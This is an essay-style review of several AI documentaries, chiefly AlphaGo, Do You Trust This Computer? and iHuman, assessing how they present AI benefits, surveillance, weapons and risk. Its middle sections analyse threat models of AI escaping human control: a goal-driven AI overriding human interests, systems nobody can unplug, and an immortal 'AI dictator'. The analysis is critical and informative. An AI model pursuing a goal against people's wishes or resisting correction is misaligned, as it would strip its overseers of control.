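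The film's discussion of risk comes between games two and three and takes up roughly 3% of the words in the transcript. It follows a remark that online commentators had begun to call AlphaGo "he" or "she". The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but one of them, probably Bostrom, says that treating AI systems as people is a big obstacle to understanding how they might affect the world. He complains that every conversation about risk comes with a picture of the Terminator and its glowing red eyes. The next speaker says that today's AI is closer to "a smart washing machine". Another grants that people are right to see a danger that researchers might "miss that threshold" as they improve their systems, and adds that some people are already thinking about it.

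Then a speaker for DeepMind, presumably Hassabis, describes a plan for the leading companies, such as IBM and Microsoft, to agree on how to use AI ethically. He says DeepMind is leading that discussion. A last speaker welcomes the contact between AI researchers and academics who think about the long term, and then game three begins.

Everything in this passage is reasonable, and the point about the Terminator is better than Herzog's Cylon joke. But nobody says what lies beyond the threshold, how researchers would notice they had reached it, or why competing companies would hold one another back. The passage gives viewers the impression that there are risks but the people responsible have them under control. Rees is probably also the speaker who later expects machines to gain our confidence, and if so, he comes across mainly as an optimist. Someone who saw only this film would not learn what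 *Superintelligence* is about.

Science & Film's review, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, describes the film's treatment of ethics as a "passing mention" and says that Kohs made little effort to look beyond conference rooms.

### Whose film is it?

HanCinema's *Documentary About Go Champ Lee Se-dol to Premiere at Tribeca*, a Korean news item from 2017, called *AlphaGo* "essentially an extended promo, made by Google DeepMind", but gave no evidence. Moxie Pictures names itself as the production company, and Hollander's festival page lists three producers and an executive producer, but neither source says who commissioned or paid for the film.

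Kohs filmed DeepMind's planning meetings, its control room during the games and the researchers' private fears about the program. A review on the film site J.B. Spins called this "unfettered access" and noted that Kohs didn't have the same access to Lee's side. Viewers therefore see Lee mostly as DeepMind's opponent. Hassabis, Silver and Fan appeared with Kohs after the premiere.

DeepMind deserves some credit for letting Kohs show its program going wrong, though winning the match made this easier. The public might not have seen such candid footage if AlphaGo had collapsed in all five games.

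Kohs knew nothing about Go or AlphaGo when he began. In a statement published by the festival SIFF, he calls this an advantage because it let him approach people with "pure curiosity". His newness to the subject made the film easy to follow but left him poorly placed to challenge what the researchers told him. The film even makes the hardware look flatteringly simple. The team packs a laptop for the flight to Seoul as if it held AlphaGo, but the match against Fan had needed 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, as Brenden Lake, a data scientist at New York University, pointed out in his review for MIT Technology Review.

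An outside film-maker might have asked Hassabis which "pitfalls" he had in mind when he signed the open letter of January 2015. They might also have asked what Google expected in return for its money, or asked a researcher with no stake in DeepMind how far skill at Go carries over to anything else. The plan for a club of companies deserved a follow-up too. Nobody in the film mentions the Partnership on AI, which DeepMind, Google, IBM, Microsoft and others founded in September 2016, seven months before the premiere.

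### What critics made of it

The film has a Tomatometer score of 100%, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo (film)*, but the score is based on only ten reviews, compared with 143 for *Lo and Behold*. It shows little more than that those ten critics didn't dislike the film.

Critics liked it mainly as a sports film. The Los Angeles Times' *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* called it "lively" and "compelling". The reviewer seemed surprised, and credited Kohs's years at NFL Films. Lake admired how the editing conveyed hours of thought through a few expressions on Lee's face, so that people who had never seen a Go board could follow the action. He thought the players' story worked better on screen than the scientists'.

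They agreed less about what it meant for everyone else. Kermode, writing for Eye for Film, saw historic importance in it because the rest of humanity would have to make the same adjustment as Lee. Mueller (2017) found its ideas about the future "both tantalizing and terrifying". Lake was calmer, observing that AlphaGo's methods suited specific tasks with huge amounts of data and that literature, music and comedy might be safe for a long time. A student reviewer for the Rochester Institute of Technology's magazine praised the film for not casting AI in a negative light and came away more willing to embrace it, but a viewer on a forum for Go players wrote that the film makes you "want to root against Deepmind".

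In The Verge's review, *How will we face being defeated by machines?*, the critic found the music as pushy as a reality show's but thought the people on screen were honest. The film's final lesson is that you fight, lose, learn something and improve. The critic accepted this for Lee but doubted it would help anyone else, because few people will meet AI in such a neat contest. They will meet it as star ratings they can't dispute, news feeds that manipulate them and software that takes over their work. The review dismissed the idea that AI would soon "go rogue", so it faulted the film for neglecting present harms rather than superintelligence.

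This criticism is right about the contest. Lee had agreed to play, knew the rules, knew his opponent was a machine, and could go home afterwards. A person turned down for a loan by an algorithm may have none of these advantages.

### After the match

Kohs ends the film on a hopeful note. One speaker says that move 37 led to move 78, that Lee improved by playing the machine and that his "humanness was expanded". Lee says the match reminded him why he plays Go, and his pleasure looks genuine. The evidence that he improved is one win in five games, which he got partly because the program had a flaw.

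Lee retired from professional Go in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He also attributed his famous win in game four to a bug in AlphaGo, which makes what Go players had called a divine move somewhat less impressive. AI may not have been his only reason for retiring, since he had also fallen out with the association that runs professional Go in South Korea. A viewer commenting on a YouTube copy of the film called the retirement the saddest part of the story and wondered why nobody mentioned it.

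In 2024 Lee told the *New York Times* that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his whole world and that he could no longer enjoy the game. He said he had faced the problem early and that others would face it too, perhaps without a happy ending. This warning is more explicit than any Kohs included, but it is about people's sense of worth when machines surpass them at the work they love, not about AI escaping human control. Fan, who had lost more heavily, drew the opposite lesson. He wrote for Google Arts & Culture that he had first feared for the future of Go but later saw his match as the start of a new era for it.

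DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, after it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Kohs kept filming at the company. His 84-minute film *The Thinking Game* (2024) follows Hassabis's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks. Its high point is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and brought Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a partial answer to Véliz, because biologists can use protein shapes to study diseases and design drugs.

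The later film has the same strengths and the same drawback. Apple TV's *The Thinking Game* advertises "unprecedented access" to DeepMind's headquarters, and Google announced that the film would be free on DeepMind's YouTube channel from 25 November 2025. Deciphr AI's *The Thinking Game*, a summary of the film's transcript, mentions the ethics of general AI and the need for countries to cooperate on it. Kohs again told the story from inside the company, after spending five years filming its attempt to build the kind of machine Bostrom had warned about.

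## What case does Do You Trust This Computer? make?

Chris Paine was the first of the four directors to build a whole film around a warning about AI. His speakers argue that AI is already changing medicine, work, war and elections, and that people may lose control of it once it becomes much more capable than they are. The film's boldest conclusions depend on the argument about control, but that argument takes up only about two of the 35 pages in the dialogue list for the theatrical cut of June 2018.

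### Benefits, data and jobs

Paine opens with a line from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master", and soon shows a robot crushing a skull in *Terminator 2*. Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, then complains that Hollywood has managed to "inoculate" the public. People have seen so many films about machines rising up that a serious warning sounds like another one, and he admits to feeling a little silly as he gives such a warning.

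This is a plausible account of why warnings fail, but Paine doesn't act on it. He uses clips from *2001*, *WarGames*, *Forbidden Planet*, *Ex Machina*, *RoboCop* and *The Matrix*, mostly for their menacing machines. From *2001*, he shows only HAL, the ship's computer, refusing to open the doors. He could have made better use of HAL. As CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2018) points out, HAL somehow concludes that killing the crew is the best way to carry out its mission, which is close to what Stuart Russell fears.

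The film then briefly covers the benefits of AI. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, has lost several relatives to car accidents and thinks automation could almost eliminate such accidents. Brian Herman, a neurosurgeon, describes software that instantly applies what it learned from a million mammograms to a new one. Ray Kurzweil expects people to stop ageing. Russell then asks how a smarter machine could fail to be a better one, and says he came to find that question a bit naive.

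Paine's speakers first discuss personal data. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, says an online shop's software may calculate that a person like you will pay two cents more, and raise the price. He says the law doesn't specify how companies may use such data, so everyone relies on the companies' goodwill. John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, calls free online services a Faustian bargain.

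On jobs, James Barrat cites Baxter, a factory robot that costs about as much as a minimum-wage worker earns in a year. He reckons it replaces three such workers because it never rests. He also expects four million American drivers and seven million data-entry workers to be out of work soon. Nolan adds that violence soon follows when a civilisation loses its jobs.

The most interesting interviewee in this part is Enrique Jacome, a gynaecologist who does most of his hysterectomies with a surgical robot. He now does about one open operation a year, and he feels uncomfortable because he no longer remembers how to open patients. Herman says of medicine generally that "we are a slave to the technology because we can't go back". Surgeons use the robot because it works, and after some years they can't do without it. People can lose control this way without superintelligence or bad intentions. Paine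 filmed a real case of this but treats it as a story about jobs.

He then moves to machines that deal with feelings. Rana el Kaliouby, whose company Affectiva makes software that reads emotions from faces, lets schoolchildren steer a toy robot by smiling and raising their eyebrows. In Osaka, Hiroshi Ishiguro shows Erica, an android he has given two simple desires, to be well recognised and to take risks. Erica tells him that she likes Shiba Inu dogs. Nolan concludes that software with a friendly face will be able to manipulate people easily, since he can make someone like him just by smiling a lot.

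### Weapons and two open letters

Russell says autonomous weapons keep him awake. Once a drone's camera feeds into an AI system, little more is needed to make a weapon that picks its own targets. Russell calls these weapons of mass destruction because one person could attack a large population without anyone having to guide each weapon. Sean Gourley, who heads the AI company Primer, says the US defense secretary has ruled out fully autonomous attack vehicles, then asks what America will do when China and Russia deploy them.

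Earlier in the film, Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, tells some history that suggests an answer. Before the First World War, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story about submarines blockading civilians, and the Royal Navy mocked him. Britain and the United States were horrified when Germany used submarines that way, and Singer says this was why America entered the war. Yet five hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. MaryAnn Johanson, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, singled out this passage as enlightening, and it is among the film's best. It is also an argument against relying on a ban, because a country that had condemned a weapon on principle adopted it the same day it was attacked. The July 2015 weapons letter contains a counterargument, that treaties against chemical and biological weapons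 had worked, but nobody in the film mentions them.

Later in the passage on weapons, Paine introduces the July letter but confuses it with the January letter on beneficial AI. His news clips are about the July letter, and an Al Jazeera report takes the phrase "years, not decades" from it. But Max Tegmark's summary, that the field should move from "pure undirected intelligence" towards beneficial intelligence, fits the January letter much better. The Future of Life Institute's January letter draws almost the same contrast, saying that AI research has mostly produced techniques "neutral with respect to purpose" and recommending work on making AI beneficial. The institute's July letter also ends by stating that the field's goal should be to benefit humanity, but a one-sentence summary of it would surely have mentioned weapons.

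Russell's figure adds to the doubt. He tells Paine that "that letter" had 6,000 signatories. According to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed the July letter by 29 July, already twice Russell's total. His figure also doesn't match the number of researchers or of other signatories in the later count from Stop Killer Robots. Russell may have meant the number of researchers at some later date, or he too may have been talking about the January letter, which eventually had more than 11,000 signatories and so must have passed 6,000 at some point.

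The January letter said that researchers could start at once on concrete projects to make AI do what people want. Viewers misled by Paine's mistake into thinking Tegmark is describing a weapons ban never learn that this research exists, although it is the most direct response to the argument they hear a few minutes later.

### The argument for losing control

The Future of Life Institute lets Paine film a private dinner, where Russell tells the guests that AI is on a road that leads off a cliff. He describes a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games from only the screen image and the score. If a newborn baby could play 40 games at a superhuman level by the afternoon, he says, its parents would think it was possessed. Musk says that DeepMind is "absolutely focused" on creating superintelligence. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, lists the Go and poker champions whom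 computers have beaten.

The speakers then set out a case in short turns. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. AI research will not stop when machines reach human level (Barrat).
2. An AI that pursues one goal may override other things people care about (Russell).
3. It can do this without malice (Musk).
4. People should start working on the problem now, because breakthroughs can come suddenly (Russell and Tegmark).

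The film gives the first premise fair support. Barrat argues that nobody will reach human level and then say "okay, let's stop research". Paine has already shown why they wouldn't, with companies racing to buy talent and armies afraid of falling behind. The games are also evidence, because the programs kept improving after they caught up with the best players, though each did so at only one skill. David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz champion Watson, says most language software of the day merely tracks how words appear together and has no logical model of the world. He expects that to change in three to five years but gives no reason. The step from many separate skills to general intelligence therefore rests on the confidence of speakers such as Musk, who calls it "very obvious".

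Russell states the second premise in one sentence, using the example of an AI told to cure cancer. He doesn't describe how the AI would do this or what its method would conflict with, whereas Musk explains both in Herzog's film with his example of a hedge fund. A sceptical viewer will ask why a machine clever enough to cure cancer wouldn't understand that people also want to stay alive. Nobody in the film gives the usual reply, that the machine might understand this and still not act on it because its goal is only to cure cancer. Paine does present evidence for the premise, Facebook's news feed, but only in the last part of the film, and he never connects it to Russell's example.

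Musk's anthill analogy supports the third premise well, because an analogy is enough to show that something is possible. Road builders destroy ants without hating them, so destruction doesn't require hatred. The analogy doesn't show how likely AI is to do the same to us. People will build the AI and choose its goal, which ants didn't do with the road builders. That should put us in a better position than the ants, unless choosing a good goal is as hard as Russell thinks. The analogy therefore depends on the second premise.

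For the fourth, Russell tells a story about nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. (The dialogue list has him calling it "moonshot", probably a slip for "moonshine".) Leo Szilard read this the next morning, was annoyed, and within a few months worked out how a chain reaction could work. Russell thinks three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence.

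The story shows that a leading expert can be wrong about what is impossible. But Russell chose it because the expert was wrong, and it would be just as easy to list inventions that experts promised and nobody delivered. It also took another nine years for anyone to build a working reactor from Szilard's idea. A little earlier, Paine shows a newspaper headline predicting that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans at Go. That example is more relevant because it concerns AI itself.

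Tegmark has a better argument, which doesn't require superintelligence to be close. He says that if it takes 20 years to learn how to keep AI beneficial, people should start today. If the research does take 20 years, it could wait 80 years if superintelligence is 100 years away, but it is already five years late if superintelligence is 15 years away. Nobody in the film knows when superintelligence will arrive. Musk says "We have five years" and then says it will come in his lifetime. Horvitz compares the AI of 2018 to the Wright brothers' first flight and expects machines beyond human control in about 65 years.

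This disagreement supports Tegmark's argument. Someone who thinks 65 years is the most likely answer, but sees a one in ten chance of less than 20, accepts up to a one in ten chance of being too late if they wait. The main objection is that early safety research may be wasted because researchers don't yet know what the dangerous systems will be like. This objection is serious, but it would count most against expensive measures, and a modest research programme was cheap in 2018. Horvitz raises a different doubt when he asks whether we should worry and answers, "I'm not sure it's going to help." Paine plays the remark over a shot of the beach at Kitty Hawk.

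Even if all four premises are true, people lose control only if they can't correct the AI or turn it off. This is the most important step in the argument, and the film only asserts it. Tegmark says only that we must be "open to the possibility". Near the end of the film, Gourley says nobody could unplug a system that had spread across the planet and even the solar system. No such system existed, and he doesn't explain how one would spread so far before anyone intervened.

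Paine follows the argument with an operation that seems to count against it. Herman is placing a coil in a patient's brain to treat an aneurysm, and the coil barely holds. He stops, with perhaps a 20% risk of "a very bad situation". Afterwards he says he let his relationship with the patient weigh on him when he should have considered only the safest route. An AI would have felt nothing, he says, and "I want to be AI in this case." Pursuing a single goal is a virtue when the goal is as clear as getting a patient safely through an operation, but it becomes a danger when the goal is as broad as curing cancer. Herman asks whether AI can be compassionate, which leads Paine to ask passers-by whether a robot could be conscious. Like Herzog's question about the internet's dreams, this is a distraction, since none of the four premises involves consciousness.

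### The flash crash, Tay and Facebook

The last part of the film begins with Kaplan's claim that machines are "natural psychopaths", which he illustrates with the flash crash of 2010. He says that computers were starting more than 60% of trades on the stock exchange by then, and that a computer with a goal will pursue it relentlessly.

His explanation doesn't fit the example very well. Justin Wisz, another speaker, explains it better by saying that algorithms responded to algorithms. If a thousand programs each sell when a price falls by 1%, one large sale can set off the first few, and their sales push the price down further and set off more. Each program does what its owner wanted, but together they cause the damage. CleanTechnica's reviewer doubted that this was AI at all, arguing that a human trader had tricked simple if-then rules into selling, and suggested the term "Artificial Stupidity".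 The crash is still a fair warning about handing decisions to fast machines, but weak evidence about very intelligent ones.

In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that learned from the messages people sent it. Within 24 hours, trolls had taught it to write racist abuse. "Nobody had foreseen this," says the journalist Hannes Grassegger. The episode supports the modest claim that the makers of a learning system can't always predict what it will learn in public. But it is also an example of people keeping control, because Microsoft quickly took Tay offline.

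Facebook's news feed is a stronger example. Nearly two billion people spend almost an hour a day on it, Michal Kosinski says, and Facebook's engineers struggle to remove the false stories that helped keep users engaged, because nobody can read all the news. This is Russell's cancer example with a real company and a real goal. The two passages are about seven pages apart in the dialogue list, and a sentence connecting them would have given the second premise the evidence it lacked. Like Jacome's surgical robot, the feed is also something people have come to depend on and would find hard to give up.

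Without that sentence, the film seems to be about two subjects. Johanson thought Paine was confusing an AI that surpasses people with companies that abuse people's data. She saw a connection, since AI learns from data and may learn to manipulate people with it, but felt it "never quite gels". Nolan separates the subjects further when he says that AI "won't have to actually be that smart" to disrupt civilisation. If he is right, viewers can worry about Facebook even if they don't believe the claims about superintelligence.

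In the passage on Cambridge Analytica, Grassegger describes a loop in which a campaign sends false news to chosen people, watches how they react on Facebook and adjusts the next message, until it is managing a population in real time. Nolan qualifies his description of the company's powers with "according to its own hype" and "allegedly". Urban, without such qualifiers, calls the 2016 election "the perfect example" of AI producing and spreading fake news to achieve a result. Kosinski says he warned in 2013 that such targeting was possible. He also says he is training networks to infer people's politics and sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, which could be a matter of life and death in less free countries.

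### Must people merge with AI?

The film then turns to what people should do. Musk says, "If you can't beat them, join them." He thinks AI must not be "the Other" and that people will have to merge with it or be left behind, but he adds that he could be wrong and would welcome a better idea.

Several speakers seem to agree with him, but they have different things in mind. El Kaliouby means a partnership like the one she has with her phone, which stores numbers for her. Kurzweil means something close to becoming God. Nolan talks about bandwidth, the speed at which information passes between a person and a machine, as does Shivon Zilis, an adviser to AI companies who was then a director of OpenAI. Zilis says people take in a lot through their eyes but put out very little because they have to speak or type. A direct link to the brain could speed up their output. Musk had founded Neuralink to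 build such a link, but nobody mentions this on camera.

A faster link between the brain and AI would help with one part of the danger that Russell and Musk have described. The anthill story depends on a huge gap in ability between the builders and the ants, and people with AI attached to their brains might narrow that gap and supervise other machines better. The link would do little about the second premise, because an AI with a badly chosen goal still has that goal when its owner can talk to it faster, and an owner can't tell the AI about something important that they haven't thought of. Merging also wouldn't stop somebody else from building an AI with no human attached, which might well be quicker because it wouldn't have to wait for a human brain.

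The brain interfaces Musk proposes as a remedy may also come too late. Urban interviewed Musk at length for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), where Musk estimated that people without disabilities could use a brain interface in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam, whom Urban also consulted, thought it might take 50. In Paine's film, Musk says we have five years, which would mean until about 2023. He doesn't say what happens then, but if he means superintelligence, his own estimates put it before the interfaces are ready.

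Urban's article explains why Musk reached this conclusion. In 2015 Musk told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligence at all. Two years later he said that his warnings had had no effect, so he would have to help develop AI in a good way. Merging is therefore his second choice, in case people won't stop building AI. Paine's viewers hear Musk say that they must merge or fall behind, but Paine leaves out that Musk had once preferred not to build superintelligence.

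### Democratized AI and the immortal dictator

Musk has the last speech in the film. The least frightening future he can think of is one with "democratized AI", because a company or small group that developed a "god-like" superintelligence could take over the world. He says a human dictator eventually dies, but an AI dictator would live forever and people could never escape it.

Halfway through, he shifts from people who rule because they own an AI to an AI that is itself the ruler. Spreading AI widely is a sensible answer to the first danger, but it may make the second worse. In the anthill story it makes no difference who owns the machine, and the more people build one, the more chances there are for somebody to get its goal wrong. Suppose each project has a probability *p* of producing an AI that nobody can correct, and the projects fail independently. With N projects, the chance that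 at least one goes wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. If *p* is 5%, that chance is about 40% for ten projects. Real projects would copy one another's mistakes and precautions, so the exact figure means little, but more projects would still mean more risk.

The obvious reply is that the other nine AIs could restrain the bad one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a March 2016 message preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that many agents "with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk replied, "Sounds good". The argument works if no AI gets far ahead of the others and if defending is about as easy as attacking. Russell denies something like the second condition earlier in Paine's film, when he says that one person with "a little program" could use autonomous weapons to kill large numbers of people.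 The film treats wide availability as the danger when it discusses weapons but as the cure when it discusses superintelligence, without anyone remarking on the difference.

Musk knew of the objection. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted wrote to him that sharing AI openly was no panacea and might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that if AI suddenly became far more capable and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough computers. He therefore thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

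"Democratized" could mean that everyone can build a powerful AI, which would multiply the chances of an accident. It could also mean only that everyone enjoys the benefits of one, which would leave a small group in control of it, the danger Musk warns about in the same speech. Urban deals with this more openly in Wait But Why than Paine does. He grants that publishing research also helps the "bad guys" and calls this a serious concern. He also separates Musk's two fears, presenting OpenAI as the answer to monopoly and merging with AI as the answer to an AI that nobody can control. Musk later combined them again, saying in Axios' *Elon Musk* that Neuralink's aim was symbiosis with AI and "a sort of democratization of intelligence".

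In April 2016 he had also cited Tay as a reason to ensure that the power of AI was "widely distributed". Tay was a strange example, because it went wrong when Microsoft let the general public teach it.

Musk had left OpenAI by the time the film opened. OpenAI (2024) says he left in February 2018, after asking for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The company published this while Musk was suing it, so it had a motive to make him look bad. If its account is accurate, Musk had recently tried to take control of OpenAI himself, though the film ends with his warning against AI in the hands of a small group.

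After Musk's speech, a caption notes that AI is a multi-billion dollar industry "with almost no regulations", which implies that there should be some. But the film doesn't make clear what viewers should ask politicians for. Nolan has just said that people can't stop the forces they have unleashed, and he said earlier that no regulator could adapt fast enough to control AI in finance. Nonfics noticed that Paine puts the campaign for international rules on weapons in the middle of the film, where it is easy to dismiss as improbable, and ends with the idea of merging with AI.

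### Is the film shallow or alarmist?

As of May 2026, the film had a Tomatometer score of 69% on Rotten Tomatoes, with nine of 13 reviews positive. The positive reviewers included Ken Jaworowski of the *New York Times*, who called it "sleek and engaging", and John DeFore of *The Hollywood Reporter*. In an extract on Telescope Film, DeFore wrote that the film strained to contain such a sprawling topic but was more thoughtful than some of its predecessors. He liked hearing from Musk and thought Nolan was even better.

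Critics most often complained that the film is shallow. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* called it "breezy to a fault" because the speakers had time only for the basics, but recommended it as a lively introduction. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”* described it as no deeper than the Sunday papers. Johanson called it a "slick gloss" and suggested that the subject needed a television series.

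The critics who found the film short on depth are right about its central argument. Combustible Celluloid, whose critic was one of them, lists 26 people in the cast. The film runs 78 minutes, which allows an average of three minutes each, less the time given to film clips. Russell explains how a goal can go wrong in 36 words. Singer's story about submarines is about four times as long, which helps explain why critics remembered it. Paine was making an introduction, but that doesn't excuse the missing steps in the argument, because newcomers need them more than experts do.

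The Village Voice also said the film leaves out Silicon Valley's lack of diversity and a system that puts the wishes of "tech titans like Musk" above ethics. The film doesn't address diversity at all, but it partly covers the second subject. Kaplan and Markoff question what Google and Facebook do with people's data, and Musk warns about a company taking over the world. None of them applies such questions to Musk or anyone else on screen, which was also Vice's main objection.

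Other critics said the film lacked a remedy. Movie Nation's favourable *Documentary Review* (2018) found no "action" step of the kind that normally ends a persuasive speech. J.B. Spins asked what the missing regulations should be, found the film scattershot and preferred *AlphaGo*. Johanson pointed out that people were already working on answers, but none of them appear in the film. The film does make at least one definite proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons, though Paine drops it after a few minutes.

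Whether the film is alarmist is a separate question from whether it is shallow. Combustible Celluloid found it frightening, "almost gleefully so". Film Threat, which gave it eight out of ten and found its speakers credible, said it "plants the seeds of paranoia". GeekWire's *Elon Musk in "Do You Trust This Computer?"* suggested streaming it as an alternative to the new horror film *A Quiet Place*. According to Cybercrime Magazine's *Movie Review* (2025), the *New York Times* thought the warnings dire enough to make viewers suspicious of their phones.

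Much of what the speakers say is more measured than this suggests. Tegmark says people "might" lose control, Russell says nobody knows what happens next, and Horvitz puts the danger decades away. Musk is the main exception, with his "one hundred percent". Another is Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher who appears only in the opening montage, where he says without giving a reason that machines will "eventually be killing us". Paine includes nobody who argues that these fears are exaggerated, though such people were easy to find. Johanson mentions Eric Schmidt of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical" in 2016.

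The charge of alarmism fits the film's presentation better than its words. The Critical Movie Critics' *Movie Review* complained of loud, overdramatic music under about two-thirds of the film and said it weakened a subject that was serious enough without it. The film's dialogue list supports this criticism, because its compiler also described the pictures and music, with notes such as "Scary drones", "Boston Dynamics' scary robots" and "Beat for dramatic purposes".

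Paine presents two similar results, the first as funny and the second as unsettling. Andrew Ng laughs as he describes the network that learned to recognise cats, and Paine plays a montage of cat videos. Later Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, describes a network that learned to track faces although nobody had trained it to. He calls this "spooky" and says that there is "something else going on there, it's not just programming". But Ng's network had also learned to detect faces, and he had explained that he expected this because faces appear so often in videos.

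## What does iHuman say about AI and power?

Tonje Hessen Schei, the director of *iHuman*, thinks AI has already given a small group too much power, whereas Musk ends Paine's film by warning that a small group might one day use it to take over the world. She looks at how technology companies, police forces and armies use AI, and follows two researchers who hope to build machines that may escape everyone's control.

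### How Hessen Schei made the film

Hessen Schei had already made two films about people and machines. *Play Again* (2010) is about children addicted to digital media, and *Drone* won the Amanda and the Gullruten, Norway's national awards for film and television, according to the Norwegian Film Institute's *iHuman will have its World Premiere at IDFA*.

She told Business Doc Europe that she had spent nearly five years inside the AI industry. She first planned a more balanced film. According to an early proposal on the site of Good Pitch, a forum where documentary makers look for backers, it would show AI improving health care and helping to meet the UN's sustainability goals. Little of that is in the finished film. By the premiere she thought the problems "totally outweighed" the benefits and said that most of the industry's money went into "spying, brainwashing and killing". One of her speakers,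 probably the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says almost the same thing near the start of the film. His claim seems less extreme once he explains that he is counting the advertising industry.

Public bodies, foundations and broadcasters supported the film. The credits on Cinephil's page include the Norwegian Film Institute, Arts Council Norway, the free-speech foundation Fritt Ord and the European Union's MEDIA programme. The broadcasters were Norway's NRK and the European channel ARTE, with Germany's ZDF. Hessen Schei's company, UpNorth Film, produced it with Made in Copenhagen, Think-Film Impact Production and three Norwegian co-producers. No technology company appears in the credits, so she had no sponsor like NetScout to satisfy. One interviewee, Věra Jourová, was a member of the European Commission, which runs the MEDIA programme, but she speaks only briefly.

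Between the interviews, an abstract animated figure represents AI. Theodor Groeneboom, whom Göteborg Film Festival calls an Oscar-winning animator, designed it. According to *iHuman (film)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it develops as the film goes on. One Room With A View (2020) compared it to a monster by H. R. Giger, who designed the creature in *Alien*. An abstract shape is an improvement on the Terminator, because nobody will expect AI to look like it. But it makes AI seem like one growing creature, when most of the film is about separate systems with different owners, such as Facebook's news feed and a police database.

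### Faces and digital footprints

Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist from Paine's film, begins with the amount of data people leave behind. He says that in 2012 the average person produced 500 megabytes a day, and that one day's data for all of humanity, printed on paper, would make a stack reaching from the earth to the sun four times over. That seems too high, since with seven billion people, 3,000 characters on a sheet and ten sheets to the millimetre, the stack would reach about three-quarters of the way to the sun. The exact amount matters less than how much a program can infer from the data. Kosinski studied Facebook likes, credit card records and browsing histories, and says that with enough of any of them he could predict people's behaviour and intimate traits.

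Kosinski repeats his warning from Paine's film that software can infer sexual orientation from a photograph, and adds that similar programs might identify atheists, whom Saudi Arabia can punish with death. In the study he published with Yilun Wang in 2018, software given photographs of one gay and one straight man picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Finding gay men in a whole population is much harder, and Kosinski doesn't warn about the people such software would misidentify. If 5% of men are gay, a program that correctly flags 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men out of every 1,000 men, so more than four in five of those flagged would be straight.

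Kosinski acknowledges that by warning people he "may also give some people new ideas". He is now interested in whether faces can reveal depression or a tendency to commit crimes. Critics compare this to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. He replies that bad arguments for a claim in the past don't make the claim false, which is correct but isn't evidence that the claim is true.

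Kosinski concludes that privacy is gone and that societies should prepare for a "Post-Privacy Age". Hessen Schei then cuts to Jourová, who asks what Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor who selected prisoners for death, would have done with facial recognition. This is Hessen Schei's best reply to any of the film's speakers, because if losing privacy is that dangerous, people have a reason to defend whatever privacy remains.

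Kosinski says that Cambridge Analytica once claimed to have based its models on his work, and that hundreds of others use similar methods. The Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid calls him the man behind the company's algorithms, which is a much stronger claim than his own.

Hao Li, a computer graphics researcher, also warns about a technology he helped develop. He shows how to make a *deepfake*, a video in which deep learning puts one person's face on another or makes someone appear to say things they never said. This requires footage of two people, a source and a target. Li says the method is useful for comedy and other creative work but could quickly get out of control "if it gets into the wrong hands". He also says government and military intelligence agencies fund much of his research, so at least one of the groups the film warns about already had access to it.

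### Police, armies and Google

When policing software relies on biased arrest records, it can create what one speaker in iHuman calls a "feedback loop". Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police have made 60 arrests in one and 40 in the other because they stop more people in the first. If the software divides patrols in the same proportion, officers will make about 60 and 40 arrests again, and the records will never show that the districts have equal crime. If the police send all their extra officers to the district with more arrests, the gap will grow.

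A lawyer, probably Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, says that linking cameras, face recognition and government databases creates a "surveillance time machine", because the authorities can "hit rewind" on anyone's life. Police normally need a reason to start following a person. With years of stored footage, they can pick the person first and look for a reason afterwards. A new government would also inherit everything earlier governments had recorded, even if those governments meant no harm.

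Companies want this data for business and governments want it for security. A speaker who is probably Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, calls their growing cooperation the "Military-Tech Complex". The film's first example is Palantir, a data company that received early investment from the CIA's venture capital fund. Its software combines people's addresses, contacts, travel and social media, which helps immigration officers find them.

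The second is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that Google joined in 2017. American drones could record an entire city, but according to a defence official in the film, three teams of seven people could examine only 15% of the footage. Google was to help train software to examine the rest. Most of its employees didn't know about the project. A reporter, evidently Lee Fang of The Intercept, says Google told staff the work was worth at most $9 million, while internal emails showed the company expected its value to grow to as much as $250 million. Some employees resigned and others signed a petition.

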